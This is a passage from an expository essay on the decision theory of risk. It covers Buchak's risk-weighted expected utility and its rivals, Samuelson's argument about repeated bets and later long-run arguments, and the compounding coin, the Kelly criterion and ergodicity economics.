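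How much worse the disappointment has to be depends on the other utilities. If $5 million has twice the utility of $1 million, then L4 beats L3 only if winning nothing in L3 has a utility below −9, which makes the regret more than nine times as bad as a million dollars is good. If $5 million has only 1.2 times the utility of $1 million, any utility below −1 is enough. Regret is therefore a believable explanation for someone who has little use for the extra $4 million, but becomes less believable the more they want it.

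The philosopher Richard Pettigrew has a more general method that does not rely on regret. In *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory* (2015), he claims that the orthodox theory can accommodate every preference that Buchak's can. He thinks an option's value should be the agent's estimate of the utility it will produce, and that this estimate should be an expectation.

His blog post *Buchak on risk and rationality III* gives the construction. The agent assigns utility to an outcome together with the act that led to it, so "2 units from the coin" and "2 units for certain" can have different utilities. To get the first from the second, we multiply by

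[r(chance of doing at least this well) − r(chance of doing better)] / (chance of exactly this outcome).

If r(p) = p², the multiplier for winning 2 units from the coin is (0.25 − 0) / 0.5 = 0.5. Two units from the coin are then worth 1 and nothing is still worth 0, so the ordinary average is 0.5, the same as the REU. Pettigrew finds this psychologically plausible, because a risk-averse agent cares about both the prize and how likely it was to get it.

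The story is less plausible for L3. With the utilities 0, 1 and 2 from before, the multiplier is 0.1 for $5 million and about 1.09 for $1 million, so winning $5 million in L3 has a utility of 0.2 and winning $1 million has a utility of 1.09. The average is correct, at 0.9901, but hardly anyone who won the $5 million would wish they had won $1 million instead.

A defender could avoid this by moving the zero of the scale. If a guaranteed $1 million has utility 0, $0 has −1 and $5 million has 1, then the three results of L3 have utilities of −1.99, 0 and 0.1, which are in a sensible order. The agent's choices are the same on both scales, so we can't use them to determine which description is right. The method shows that expected utility theory can reproduce the choices of Buchak's agents, but showing that the agents care about what the new utilities describe requires evidence other than their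 choices.

### Whether redescription can fit anything

Buchak objects that redescription makes the theory too easy to satisfy. The outcome "2 units from this coin" can result from only one act. If we may assign that outcome any utility we like, the agent's other choices do not constrain that utility.

Suppose an agent prefers a coin flip that pays 0 units on heads and 2 on tails to one that pays 1 on heads and 3 on tails. The second flip pays one unit more on either side, so any reasonable theory should count the preference as a mistake. But if we can redescribe outcomes freely, we can treat "3 units from the second flip" as a separate outcome with a utility of −10, and the agent is then maximising expected utility. We can do the same for any ranking of options, with almost any probabilities. Expected utility theory then rules nothing out, and observing some of an agent's choices no longer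 helps us predict the others.

Pettigrew's construction avoids this problem because it calculates the utility of every outcome-act pair from the utility of getting that outcome for certain and a single risk function r. It cannot represent the agent that prefers the worse coin. With linear utility, the coin for 1 or 3 is worth 1 + 2r(½) and the coin for 0 or 2 is worth 2r(½), so the first is better for every permitted r. Pettigrew shows that an agent who satisfies Buchak's axioms has a unique probability function and a utility function of this restricted kind that is unique apart from scale. His version therefore excludes the same behaviour as hers.

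Pettigrew's account uses Buchak's risk function to help determine utilities instead of weights. The two agree about which choices a rational agent can make, but disagree about whether the agent's attitude to risk is part of what the agent values.

Buchak's second objection is that Pettigrew assigns utilities to a mixture of acts and ends. She holds that in instrumental reasoning utility belongs to ends, and that an act has value only because of the ends it might bring about. Pettigrew replies that people can reasonably care about how an outcome came about, and borrows an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams. Nobody would call a man irrational for thinking that a prisoner's death at his own hands is worse than the same death at the hands of a firing squad.

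The example shows that an agent *may* have ends of this kind. Buchak's Bob, who enjoys his second $50 as much as his first, says only that he wants money. A further argument would be needed to show that he must also care about having been sure to get it.

### Desires about chances

Stefánsson and Bradley agree with Buchak that an attitude to risk differs from an attitude to money, but they see no reason to deny that it is a desire. Buchak says that we try to make the world fit our desires. They argue that Bob does this with his risk attitude when he refuses bets and hedges the ones he has.

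Buchak can accept that Bob hedges. If Bob thinks hedging is the better way to pursue money, he will hedge whether or not safety is one of his ends. Similarly, a carpenter who wants a shelf will look for a good saw without wanting the saw for its own sake. The argument shows that risk attitudes guide action, which both sides accept.

The positive account is stronger. It builds on the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's theory, in which an agent can find any proposition more or less desirable. Stefánsson and Bradley add propositions about chances, such as "I have a 50% chance of $100". An agent that desires money in proportion to its amount might find this proposition only as desirable as $25. Plotting these judgments for every chance from 0 to 1 gives a curve that works much like Buchak's risk function, but it represents the agent's desires, and the agent still chooses by averaging desirability.

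Orthodox theory requires this curve to be a straight line. Stefánsson and Bradley show that this requirement amounts to what they call chance neutrality, which means that once an agent knows whether it got the good, it must not care what its chance of getting it had been. They regard this as a claim about what an agent may value. They conclude that rationality does not require chance neutrality, because they think of rationality as consistency among an agent's attitudes.

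On Stefánsson and Bradley's account, desires for chances can vary with the good in question, so we should expect that an agent's attitude to risk may vary too. Buchak's risk function instead represents how far an agent is generally willing to risk something worse for the chance of something better. Stefánsson and Bradley mention a professional gambler who cares only about average winnings in the casino but is extremely cautious about his health. They can explain this by giving him separate curves for chances of money and chances of health. Buchak would have to explain the difference by the shape of his utility function for health, which might be steep enough near illness to account for his caution.

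A second difference involves a choice between bets on two coins. You know that one coin is fair and that the other has either two heads or two tails, but you have no idea which. Each bet pays $100 if its coin lands heads. REU assigns the same value to both bets, because heads has a subjective probability of ½ in each case. In experiments on similar choices, people tend to prefer the bet with known chances. Stefánsson and Bradley object that Buchak's theory can't explain this preference, although some philosophers think that a theory of rational choice should not endorse it.

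Their own theory also needs care here, because it can favor the trick coin, while most people prefer the fair one. If an agent values money linearly and values a half chance of $100 at $25, the bet on the fair coin is worth $25. The trick coin gives either no chance of $100 or a certainty of it, so the agent must average $0 and $100, which makes that bet worth $50. This agent should therefore prefer the trick coin.

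Stefánsson and Bradley can explain both kinds of caution only by assuming that the value of further money also falls. In their model of typical people, each extra bit of chance and each extra dollar adds less desirability than the one before, but the desirability of chances rises faster than that of money at first and more slowly later. So they explain most people's caution partly by a desire about chances and partly by the falling value of money that Bernoulli relied on.

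Choices among simple lotteries cannot separate the two parts. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky reported that the median person valued a 5% chance of $100 at $14, a 50% chance at $36 and a 95% chance at $78. We cannot infer the shape of either curve from these figures, because a bend in one can offset a bend in the other.

The objection that a theory can fit any pattern of choice also applies to this account, but only partly. Stefánsson and Bradley impose no shape on the curve for chances, so their framework would allow an agent to prefer a 40% chance of $100 to a 50% chance, which Buchak's theory forbids. But the agent must combine its desires about chances with its beliefs by averaging, as in the trick coin case, and some patterns of choice violate that requirement.

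### What might have been

In *Counterfactual Desirability*, Bradley and Stefánsson (2015) give another account of the Allais preferences, which appeals to what would have happened otherwise instead of to chances. They begin with someone who chooses an exciting but insecure job over a dull and safe one and then becomes unemployed. Unemployment may be worse for her because she could have had the safe job. Likewise, winning nothing in L3 is worse if the other lottery would certainly have paid. By contrast, someone who wins nothing in L1 would probably have won nothing in L2 as well.

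They connect this to an example by the economist Peter Diamond. A hospital has one kidney and two patients, Ann and Bob, with equal needs and claims. Many people think it better to toss a coin than to just give the kidney to either of them. If the only outcomes are "Ann gets it" and "Bob gets it", expected utility theory cannot represent this preference, because the average of two utilities is never higher than both. REU can't represent it either, because it never assigns a gamble a higher value than the gamble's best prize.

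Diamond's example isn't about caution, but it is hard to explain unless people care about something besides who gets the kidney. The patient who loses the coin toss had a chance at the kidney and would have received it if the coin had landed the other way. Bradley and Stefánsson let agents value such facts, so their theory can explain both the Allais preferences and Diamond's example. This is an advantage over REU if the two cases have the same source. If the Allais preferences come from Buchak's kind of caution and Diamond's from a concern for fairness, one theory need not explain both.

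The usual defence of the independence axiom is that only what actually happens can matter. Samuelson argued that a coin must land either heads or tails, so the result it would have brought on one side can't affect the value of the result on the other. Bradley and Stefánsson point out that this argument combines two assumptions. Ethical actualism is the view that things that never happened make no difference to how good the world is. Separability means that the value of a result on heads does not depend on the result on tails. An agent who cares about what would have happened on tails, but simply adds its value to the value of what happened on heads, satisfies separability but not ethical actualism. An agent must satisfy both to maximise expected utility, but Bradley and Stefánsson think a rational agent need not satisfy either.

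*An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) gives axioms for utilities that depend on what would have happened, offers them as a solution to the Allais paradox, and identifies the extra axiom that reduces them to ordinary utilities. A blogger who discussed the paper on a Columbia University statistics site did not see the appeal of such utilities. He questioned whether people should care about what would have happened, which axioms alone can't settle.

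### Basic without being an end

Buchak treats Bob's caution as basic, because nothing else he wants explains it, but does not count safety among his ends. Pettigrew, Stefánsson and Bradley hold that Bob's ends include more than money. On their accounts, he also wants to have been sure of getting the money, or wants chances to be distributed in a certain way, and this desire is a terminal preference in the strict sense.

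The difference would show after the gamble, as with the lottery winner who learns how low the odds were. Suppose Bob takes the coin toss after all, wins $100, and then learns that the coin had two heads. He has reason to be pleased by this only if he wanted to have been safe as well as to have the money.

The two views also open Bob's caution to different criticisms. If he wants safety for its own sake, it is no objection that he ends up with less money on average, because he has given up the money for something else he values, as people do when they buy coffee. On Buchak's view, Bob wants money and regards caution as a good way of pursuing it, so a critic can ask whether cautious agents in fact end up with more. After a single toss, the gamble would have left him with either more or less than $50, and neither result would show which policy was better. If he faces the same choice a thousand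 times, the average becomes a good guide to how much money each policy will bring him.

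## The argument that a long series of gambles removes the case for caution

In *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), Samuelson describes a bet he offered some colleagues over lunch. Each could call a coin toss, winning $200 for a correct call and losing $100 for a wrong one. Samuelson had in mind a remark by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, who defined a coward as someone who refuses two-to-one odds even when he can choose his side. One colleague refused a single bet because he "would feel the $100 loss more than the $200 gain", but offered to take a hundred. He explained that one toss was not enough for the law of averages to work in his favor, but that over a hundred tosses he was virtually sure to come out ahead.

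The colleague was right about the odds. A hundred bets win $5,000 on average, and the probability of losing money is about 0.04%, because he would have to call 33 or fewer tosses correctly. If he was also right to treat the two offers differently, an agent that expects many such bets has little reason to be cautious about any of them.

Samuelson thought the colleague had misused the law of large numbers. A longer series makes a loss less likely, but it also increases the worst possible loss, which is $10,000 for a hundred bets. Someone who looks only at the chance of coming out ahead is choosing whatever will more probably leave them better off, and by that rule they should accept a bet with a 51% chance of winning a million dollars and a 49% chance of losing a million.

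The rule can also rank options in a circle. Suppose option X gives a 51% chance of winning $1 and a 49% chance of losing $10, Y leaves you where you are, and Z gives a 51% chance of losing $1 and a 49% chance of winning $10. X will probably turn out better than Y, and Y will probably turn out better than Z. But if X and Z are independent, Z turns out better than X 74% of the time.

### Samuelson's theorem

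The colleague had told Samuelson that he believed in maximising expected utility. Samuelson proved that if an agent who maximises expected utility would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth it might reach during the hundred bets, it must also refuse the hundred.

Suppose the agent has taken 99 bets and one remains. Whatever its wealth is by then, it would do better to refuse the last bet. A series of 99 is therefore better than a series of 100. By the same reasoning 98 bets are better than 99, and so on down to none. If w is the agent's starting wealth and Sₙ its total winnings after n bets, then

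E[u(w + Sₙ)] < E[u(w + Sₙ₋₁)] < … < u(w).

A bet that lowers expected utility wherever the agent stands can't raise it by being repeated.

For a hundred bets, the condition covers every wealth level from $9,900 below the agent's current wealth to $19,800 above it. An agent that meets it is the odd agent from Rabin's argument that would not risk $200 on a fair coin for any prize. It turns down the hundred bets because winnings beyond the first few hundred dollars are worth almost nothing to it.

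Samuelson accepted that the saying "there is safety in numbers" has some truth. An insurance company that doubles the number of ships it insures also doubles its largest possible loss. If it also doubles the number of its owners, dividing the risk among more people keeps the largest possible loss per owner the same and makes each owner's result more predictable.

The colleague should therefore have asked for a hundred bets of $2 against $1. Like the single bet, these have an average gain of $50 and a worst loss of $100, but the standard deviation of the result falls from $150 to $15. With a hundred full-sized bets, it rises to $1,500. The square-root agent with $100 would pay $25 to avoid the single bet but values the hundred small ones at about $49.60.

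### When expected utility allows the colleague's pattern

Samuelson warned in a footnote that an agent who refuses a single bet may still accept a long series if it would accept single bets once richer and if losses would not lower its utility too much. He noted in another footnote that the man Ulam called a coward might simply have a utility curve with a corner at his present wealth.

Such a corner is also enough to produce the colleague's pattern. Suppose each dollar above present wealth adds 1 to utility and each dollar below it subtracts 2.5. One bet has an expected utility of ½ × 200 − ½ × 250 = −25, so the agent refuses. Two bets have an expected utility of ¼ × 400 + ½ × 100 − ¼ × 500 = 25, so it accepts. Samuelson's theorem doesn't apply, because this agent refuses the single bet only when its wealth is within about $33 of the corner.

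Ross (1999), in *Adding Risks*, argues that accepting long series of good bets is consistent with expected utility theory and "quite usual". According to Zhao's *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, an agent will accept a long enough series if utility falls more slowly than any exponential curve as losses mount. The chance of being behind after n independent favorable bets shrinks exponentially with n, which eventually outweighs the growing loss of utility.

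Exponential utility itself fails the condition, and it implies extreme caution about large losses. An agent with exponential utility who only just refuses the $200/$100 bet would pay up to about $578 to insure against a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $2,000, although the expected loss is $2.

Economists more often assume that people become less cautious as they get richer. *Samuelson's Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion* (Whelan, 2024) finds that this assumption makes the colleague's pattern harder to explain. One agent in the paper has a utility of −1/w, where w is its wealth. It needs wealth of at least $401 to accept one $200/$100 bet, $435 to accept two, $475 to accept three and $1,103 to accept eleven. With $420 it accepts one bet and refuses two, the reverse of what the colleague did, because a longer series of bets can leave it much poorer and it is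 most cautious when poor.

Ross's and Whelan's results are compatible. If an agent becomes more cautious with every dollar it loses, its utility falls at least exponentially as its losses grow, which violates Ross's condition. Whelan also considers only offers that leave the agent with some money, whereas Ross's result allows unlimited losses.

The option to stop changes the result again. Whelan's agent with $390 refuses one bet and also refuses two taken together. If it can see the first result before deciding on the second bet, it accepts the first, planning to stop if it loses and continue if it wins. But the colleague asked for a hundred bets, and under Samuelson's offer he had to play them all.

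Whelan also calculates how risk averse the colleague would have to be, assuming constant relative risk aversion and wealth of just over $10,000, the least that covers a hundred losses. His relative risk aversion would have to be above 48 for him to refuse the single bet, but below about 8.5 for him to accept the hundred. Whelan concludes that the colleague was joking or was not maximising expected utility, and thinks it most likely that losses mattered more to him than gains. A corner in the utility curve can represent this, but only if it moves with his wealth as he wins and loses. If the corner stayed at one level of wealth, a gift of $34 would make him accept the single bet.

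### The same bets under REU

Buchak's theory fits the colleague without any bend in his utility. Take again the agent with linear utility and r(p) = p². Two bets can lose $200, win $100 or win $400. The chance of at least $100 is ¾ and the chance of $400 is ¼, so the pair is worth

−200 + (¾)² × 300 + (¼)² × 300 = −$12.50.

| Number of bets | Average winnings | Value to the agent | Value per bet |
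|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50 | −$25 | −$25 |
| 2 | $100 | −$12.50 | −$6.25 |
| 3 | $150 | $9.38 | $3.13 |
| 100 | $5,000 | about $4,155 | $41.55 |

The agent refuses a single bet or a series of two but accepts a series of three. Thoma's *Risk Aversion and the Long Run* gives the value of a hundred bets as $4,004.56. The exact sum is about $4,155, but the difference does not affect her argument.

This agent values a long series of bets at the average total minus about 0.56 standard deviations. The average grows in proportion to the number of bets, but the standard deviation grows only with its square root, so the deduction per bet shrinks as the series gets longer. In expected utility theory with linear utility, a bet adds the same value whether it is taken alone or with others. This agent instead applies its risk function to the total, so a third bet that would be worth −$25 alone adds almost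 $22 to the value of the other two.

This depends on the bets being independent. If one toss settled all hundred bets, the agent would face an even chance of winning $20,000 or losing $10,000, and it would value that gamble at −$2,500.

### From a series of bets to a whole life

Few people are ever offered a hundred bets at once, but everyone makes many risky choices over a lifetime. Thoma argues that this undermines Buchak's theory as an account of ordinary caution.

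She compares cycling to work, which always takes the same time, with taking a train that may arrive early enough for a coffee or make her late. If the utilities match those of the colleague's bet, an agent with r(p) = p² that plans two journeys together will cycle both times. If it plans three together, it will take the train every time. It will also take the train both times if it plans two journeys along with a single risky lunch, even though the lunch is unrelated to the journeys.

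The agent has to know how many choices to consider together. Many decision theorists hold that a choice based on a simplified picture is rational only if the agent can reasonably expect that it would choose the same way after considering everything relevant. For an agent that makes a plan and sticks to it (a resolute agent), all its later risky choices are relevant. When it considers them together, it will treat each small gamble almost as if it cared only about the gamble's average outcome. Its risk function would then affect its choices mainly in imaginary cases where it faces only one gamble.

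Buchak could allow agents to consider their choices one at a time, or in whatever groups they like. Thoma replies that the same risk function would then be compatible with taking all, some or none of the small gambles. It could no longer represent a stable character trait and would give the agent little guidance.

This is a serious problem for the claim that Buchak's theory justifies refusing small favorable bets all one's life. It is less damaging to the claim that caution can be rational, because the agent is still cautious about its life as a whole and takes the small gambles because they add little to the spread of the total.

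Zhao makes a similar argument about moral choices. Ten hikers are trapped in an avalanche, and a rescuer can save four for certain or take an even chance of saving all ten or none. Many people would choose to save four for certain. Zhao thinks nearly all of them would prefer a policy of taking the chance if such cases kept arising, and that they should therefore take it in each case.

In another of Zhao's examples, one response to a disease saves 400 of 1,000 people for certain, and the other has an even chance of saving everyone or no one. Over a hundred independent outbreaks, the chance that the second response saves fewer people in total is about 1.8%. Zhao's figure of 2.8% includes ties. A cautious person may give unlikely bad results extra weight, so Zhao bases his argument on Ross's result about which series an agent will accept, rather than on this small chance. He extends that result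 to choices between two series.

The extension needs a further condition. Ross's condition limits how fast utility may fall as losses grow, but the rescuer's options involve only gains. Suppose that saving x people has a utility of 1 − e^(−x/5) and that utility is linear for losses, which satisfies the condition. The risky rescue is then worth the same as saving about 2.8 people for certain. Because the curve for gains is exponential, this value per avalanche doesn't depend on the number of avalanches, so the rescuer always prefers to save four each time.

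Few people would still prefer the safe policy over a hundred avalanches, when it saves 400 people and the risky one saves about 500, with a standard deviation of 50. Zhao is probably right about most people's preferences, but his argument doesn't show that everyone who meets his condition must share them.

### Options with the same average

Thoma and Zhao address choices in which the riskier option has the higher average. Wilkinson points out in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?* that their argument does not apply to options with equal averages, such as one unit for certain and a coin flip for 0 or 2 units.

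The total from n tosses has the same average as n units for certain, but it is always more spread out. So an agent with strictly concave utility prefers the sure units for every n, as does an agent with linear utility and r(p) = p².

| Number of tosses | Average total | Value to the r(p) = p² agent | Value per toss | Total shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.25 | 0.625 | 0.75 |
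| 4 | 4 | 2.91 | 0.727 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 100 | 94.4 | 0.944 | 5.6 |

The value per toss approaches one unit but never reaches it, while the total amount the agent would give up to avoid the series grows roughly with the square root of its length. The agent therefore has more to gain from the safe plan in a long series than in a short one, even though the value per toss alone might suggest that the agent is becoming indifferent.

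A risk-neutral agent that adds up its payoffs is indifferent between n tosses and n sure units, whether n is 1 or 1,000, so repetition does not create the caution here either. The cautious agent still prefers the sure units because it already disliked spread in its payoffs.

Exact equality is a special case. If the tosses have any advantage in average payoff, the r(p) = p² agent prefers them once the series is long enough. If the coin pays 2.1 units instead of 2, this takes 141 tosses. If it pays 2.01 units, it takes 12,860. Cutting the advantage to a tenth makes the required series roughly a hundred times longer. So when two options have close averages, an ordinary lifetime may not contain enough similar choices to overcome even moderate caution.

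### How long is long enough?

Wilkinson gives the example of a choice between two charities. A $50 donation to the first cures one person of blindness for certain. The same donation to the second has a 1% chance of curing 101 people and otherwise cures no one, so it cures 1.01 people on average.

In a preprint of the paper, Wilkinson says that an agent with r(p) = p² prefers the second charity once it faces the choice at least 11 times. The correct number is about 320,000, which would cost the agent some $16 million. Eleven donations to the second charity are worth about 1.1 certain cures to this agent, while eleven to the first cure 11 people. Even at 10,000 repetitions, the second charity is worth about 9,533 certain cures, fewer than the 10,000 the first provides.

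The correction strengthens Wilkinson's case, since he wanted to show that limit theorems imply little about the finite number of choices in a life. An agent with concave utility needs fewer repetitions in this example, but still thousands. The number is about 2,540 if utility is the square root of the number of cures, and about 5,060 if it is logarithmic, ln(v + 1) for v cures.

Some agents, including those with exponential utility, give the same answer however many bets they are offered. An agent that considers only the worst possible outcome will refuse even a thousand of the colleague's bets, because it could lose them all.

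The preprint presents exponential and linear utility as the exceptions. Its first theorem covers expected utility maximisers whose absolute risk aversion strictly rises or strictly falls with the amount they have, and states that they all favor the higher average in a long enough series. As stated, this is false. Take the utility function

u(v) = −e^(−v) − e^(−2v),

whose absolute risk aversion falls steadily from 2 towards 1, and offer the agent even odds of winning 2 or losing 1. Doing nothing has a utility of −2. One bet has an expected utility of about −5.1, and ten have about −486,000, although each adds half a unit on average. The agent refuses this bet at every level of wealth, so Samuelson's theorem already implies that it must refuse any number of them. The chance of a very bad total does shrink, as Wilkinson's proof requires, but the total becomes worse faster than its chance shrinks.

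Wilkinson's corresponding result for REU holds when utility is linear, the payoffs have fixed limits and the risk function is continuous. The value per play then approaches the average payoff as the number of plays grows, so the option with the higher average must eventually rank higher. For expected utility, the result holds for some utility curves and fails for others. His main conclusion, that caution can survive repetition, does not depend on the faulty theorem.

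He also replies to Thoma's point about ordinary caution. Someone who is mildly cautious in each of a long series of choices may have a more sharply curved risk function than we would infer by treating each choice as the only one.

This is plausible for the two charities, whose averages differ by 1%, but hard to believe for the colleague's bet. To refuse a hundred of those bets as a package, an agent with linear utility and a risk function of the form r(p) = pᵏ would need a k of about 1,500. It would then value a 99.9% chance of $1,000, and nothing otherwise, at less than $250. Moderate caution therefore gives little reason to refuse a long series of strongly favorable bets.

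### High stakes and short lives

One large gamble can dominate everything else in an agent's life. Suppose the r(p) = p² agent must face 10,000 independent tosses, each paying 0 or 2 units, and must also choose once between 1 unit for certain and an even chance of 2.1 units or nothing. If this were its only gamble, it would take the sure unit. With the other tosses, it takes the gamble, because the extra risk barely changes the spread of its total.

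If both options in that single choice are multiplied by 1,000, the agent takes the sure 1,000 units, which it values at about 447 units more than the even chance of 2,100. The other gambles are too small to offset a risk of this size. In this example, they lead the agent to take the even chance only when both options are scaled so that the sure amount is below about 16 units.

Choosing a career or starting a war is not one of thousands of similar choices. Wilkinson thinks such choices are important enough to keep theories of caution distinct from theories that consider only averages. Zhao accepts that one decision may outweigh the rest. Thoma limits her conclusion to small stakes, but holds that a theory is no real alternative to expected utility theory if the two agree about small-stakes gambles. Wilkinson disagrees and has the stronger case, since a mistake does the most harm when the stakes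 are high.

A short future has a similar effect. An agent with one choice left has no later gambles to balance the result, so the argument applies only if the agent is still following a plan it made when it had many choices left. Whether it should follow such a plan is a separate question about choice over time.

For moral choices, Zhao lengthens the series in another way, by suggesting that each person follow the rule that would give the best prospects if everyone followed it. An elderly rescuer's last decision is then grouped with those of all other rescuers, so it doesn't matter how many choices she has left. A critic can object that her decision does not control theirs. Zhao replies that she would be making an unjustified exception of herself.

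Pooling of this kind makes sense when the aim is to save lives, because lives saved elsewhere count towards the same moral total. It does not help a retired person who gambles her savings, because a stranger's winnings will not pay her bills if she loses.

### Repetition as a definition

Repetition can also help define the attitudes an agent brings to a single choice. In *Truth and Probability*, written in 1926, the philosopher Frank Ramsey used it to define degrees of belief. On one of his definitions, believing something to degree two-thirds means acting as would be appropriate if the situation arose three times and the belief were true in two of them.

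In Ramsey's imagined series of gambles, the proportion of successes is fixed, so the total is certain and only the average matters. An agent that acts the same way in a single case is risk-neutral in whatever units it adds up. If we apply Ramsey's definition of degree of belief to an agent that is not risk-neutral, we can mistake caution for doubt. An agent with the risk function r(p) = p² values a coin toss that gives 2 units for heads and 0 for tails at half a unit, which would suggest that it believes in heads only to degree one-quarter. Because Buchak represents attitudes to risk with a separate function, she can say that the agent believes the coin is fair and is cautious about it.

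In *A Conceptual Foundation for the Theory of Risk Aversion*, the computer scientist Yonatan Aumann (2016) defines risk aversion through repeated choices. He asks what justifies comparing a gamble with its average, especially for goods such as health or pain that have no natural units, and his definition uses no averages. In it, an agent repeatedly chooses between a gamble and the sure outcome it finds exactly as good, and always takes the sure outcome. The agent is risk averse if, with probability 1, it eventually comes to prefer the history the gambles would have given it to its own, and always does from then on. The gambles must neither grow without limit nor shrink to nothing.

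Suppose an agent ranks histories that involve no chance by the total number of units it receives. Each day it can take half a unit for certain or a fair coin flip that gives 0 or 2 units, and it always finds the two equally good. If it takes the half unit every day, it has n/2 units after n days, while the coin flips would have given it close to n. With probability 1, there is a day after which its total always stays below what the flips would have given it, which is worse by its own ranking.

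Aumann proves that a weaker version of this definition, under which the sure outcomes never end up permanently ahead, matches concave utility on a particular scale. The scale comes from how the agent trades off sure goods at different times, not from choices among gambles. An ordinary utility curve for money combines risk aversion with the possibility that a second unit today is worth less to the agent than the first. This scale already reflects any such drop in value, so any remaining concavity is risk aversion.

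The square-root agent meets only the weaker definition if it values sure units equally across days and applies the square root to its running total. As the total grows, the amount it gives up each day to avoid the coin shrinks towards zero. After n days it has given up only about (ln n)/4 units. The usual swings in the coin's total are far larger, so the agent never falls permanently behind that total, even though it is cautious every day.

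## The argument that compounding rewards caution

The bets Samuelson offered his colleagues are an example of additive repetition. The physicist Ole Peters and his co-authors often illustrate multiplicative repetition with a coin toss that multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 on heads and by 0.6 on tails.

### A favorable coin on which most players lose

One toss multiplies wealth by ½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05 on average. The tosses are independent, so expected wealth grows by 5% a round. But a head and a tail together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, whichever comes first. A player who gets equal numbers of heads and tails loses 10% every two rounds, or about 5.1% a round.

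After 100 rounds, mean wealth is about 131.5 times the starting amount. The median player, with 50 heads, ends with 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005, times the starting amount, so $100 becomes 52 cents. A player needs at least 56 heads to finish ahead, and about 14% of players get that many. Players with at least 71 heads, about one in 62,000, account for more than half of the mean.

In a blog post, Collins simulated 10,000 players who each started with $100. After 100 tosses they had $16,697 on average, but one player held 70% of the total. After 1,000 tosses the average had fallen to $24, although the expected value was more than 10²³ dollars. A group of 10,000 is far too small to include anyone lucky enough to bring the average near that figure.

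*Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (Peters and Gell-Mann, 2014) compares this compounding gamble with an additive one that has the same first toss. In the additive gamble, a player who starts with $100 wins $50 or loses $40 on every toss, however rich or poor they have become. If players may go into debt along the way, about 86% are ahead after 100 tosses, whereas about 86% are behind with compounding.

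Peters and Gell-Mann use the comparison to correct a textbook by Chernoff and Moses, which advises repeating any game with a positive expected value because the player's money is eventually bound to increase. That is true when gains add up, but when they multiply, the law of large numbers applies to the logarithms of the factors, which add from round to round. The average logarithm for this coin is ½ ln 1.5 + ½ ln 0.6, or about −0.053, so with probability 1 a player's wealth eventually shrinks towards zero.

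The coin has a higher mean than sitting out, so the two options differ in mean as well as risk. A coin that multiplies wealth by 1.5 on heads and 0.5 on tails has the same mean as sitting out, since both options multiply wealth by 1 on average. But one head and one tail together multiply wealth by 0.75, a loss of about 13.4% a round. After 100 rounds, the median player has less than a millionth of the starting amount, and about one player in 300 is ahead.

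This happens with any same-mean pair of factors, because the logarithm is concave and a mean-preserving spread therefore lowers the average logarithm. For small spreads, the lost growth per round is roughly half the variance of the return. Additive repetition has no such effect, since a thousand tosses for 0 or 2 units bring in about one unit per toss, the same as the sure option. (A factor of 0 would end play altogether, which raises further issues.)

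A risk-neutral agent is still indifferent between the two options, since expected wealth is the same after any number of rounds. Compounding makes the typical result of the risky option worse, but this is a reason for caution only if the agent cares about the typical result.

### The Kelly criterion

The players so far have had to stake everything or nothing. In 1956 John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, asked what fraction of their wealth a gambler should stake in a long series of favorable bets. *Optimal Betting* (Hakobyan and Lototsky, 2025) derives his answer from the law of large numbers.

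Suppose a player puts a fraction f of their wealth into the 1.5/0.6 coin each round and keeps the rest in cash. Heads multiplies their wealth by 1 + 0.5f and tails by 1 − 0.4f. In the long run, the logarithm of wealth grows per round by

g(f) = ½ ln(1 + 0.5f) + ½ ln(1 − 0.4f).

This is highest where its slope is zero:

0.5 / (1 + 0.5f) = 0.4 / (1 − 0.4f), so f = 0.25.

A player who stakes 25% multiplies their wealth by 1.125 on heads and 0.9 on tails, and typically gains about 0.62% a round. At a stake of 50%, the factors are 1.25 and 0.8, so one head and one tail cancel out, and above 50% the player's wealth typically shrinks. Some versions of the formula give 10% for this coin instead of 25% because, as Collins explains, they count only the money the player could lose, which is 40% of the stake.

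Kelly proved that growth per round converges to g(f) with probability 1, so someone who stakes 25% will eventually move permanently ahead of anyone who stakes a different fixed fraction on the same tosses. In 1961 the statistician Leo Breiman extended this to rivals who change their stakes from round to round. If the gap in expected log wealth between the Kelly bettor and a rival grows without limit, then with probability 1 so does the ratio of the Kelly bettor's wealth to the rival's.

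Breiman also proved that the Kelly bettor has the shortest expected time to reach a target, in the limit as the target grows. Hakobyan and Lototsky give this time as roughly the logarithm of the target, divided by g(f). Someone who stakes 25% on the coin needs about 1,110 rounds to multiply their wealth by a thousand, compared with 1,480 for someone who stakes 12.5%.

The limit can take many rounds to approach. After 100 rounds, the player who stakes 12.5% still has a 38% chance of being ahead of the Kelly bettor. It takes about 3,500 rounds for the Kelly bettor's chance of being ahead to reach 95%.

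After any number of rounds, a rival's wealth divided by the Kelly bettor's is at most 1 on average. Someone who stakes everything has 1.5/1.125 = 4/3 as much as the Kelly bettor after a head and 0.6/0.9 = 2/3 as much after a tail, which average exactly 1. Even when this average ratio is 1, the rival's mean wealth can be much higher. After 100 rounds, mean wealth is 131.5 times the starting amount for those who stake everything and only 3.5 times for Kelly bettors.

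A player who wants growth may have reason to stake less than the Kelly fraction of 25%. The Kelly stake carries a 14% chance of having lost more than half one's wealth after 100 rounds, and calculating it requires knowing the odds. If heads multiplies the stake by only 1.45, a 25% stake grows wealth by about 0.06% a round and a 12.5% stake by about 0.17%. Even with the original odds, staking twice the Kelly fraction removes all growth, while staking half of it removes only a quarter. So someone who is unsure of the odds should lean towards the smaller stake, again as a means to growth.

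### Ergodicity economics

Peters and his collaborators think this reasoning should replace the usual account of why people avoid risk. In *The Ergodicity Problem in Economics*, Peters (2019) argued that many economic puzzles disappear if we pay attention to ergodicity, or whether the average over possible outcomes equals the average over time. He and his co-authors call their approach ergodicity economics.

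Peters and Gell-Mann call a quantity ergodic if its expected value stays constant and its average over a single history converges to that value with probability 1. A person's wealth is not ergodic, whether gains add up or multiply from round to round. The change in wealth per round is ergodic when gains add up, and the change in the logarithm of wealth per round is ergodic when they multiply.

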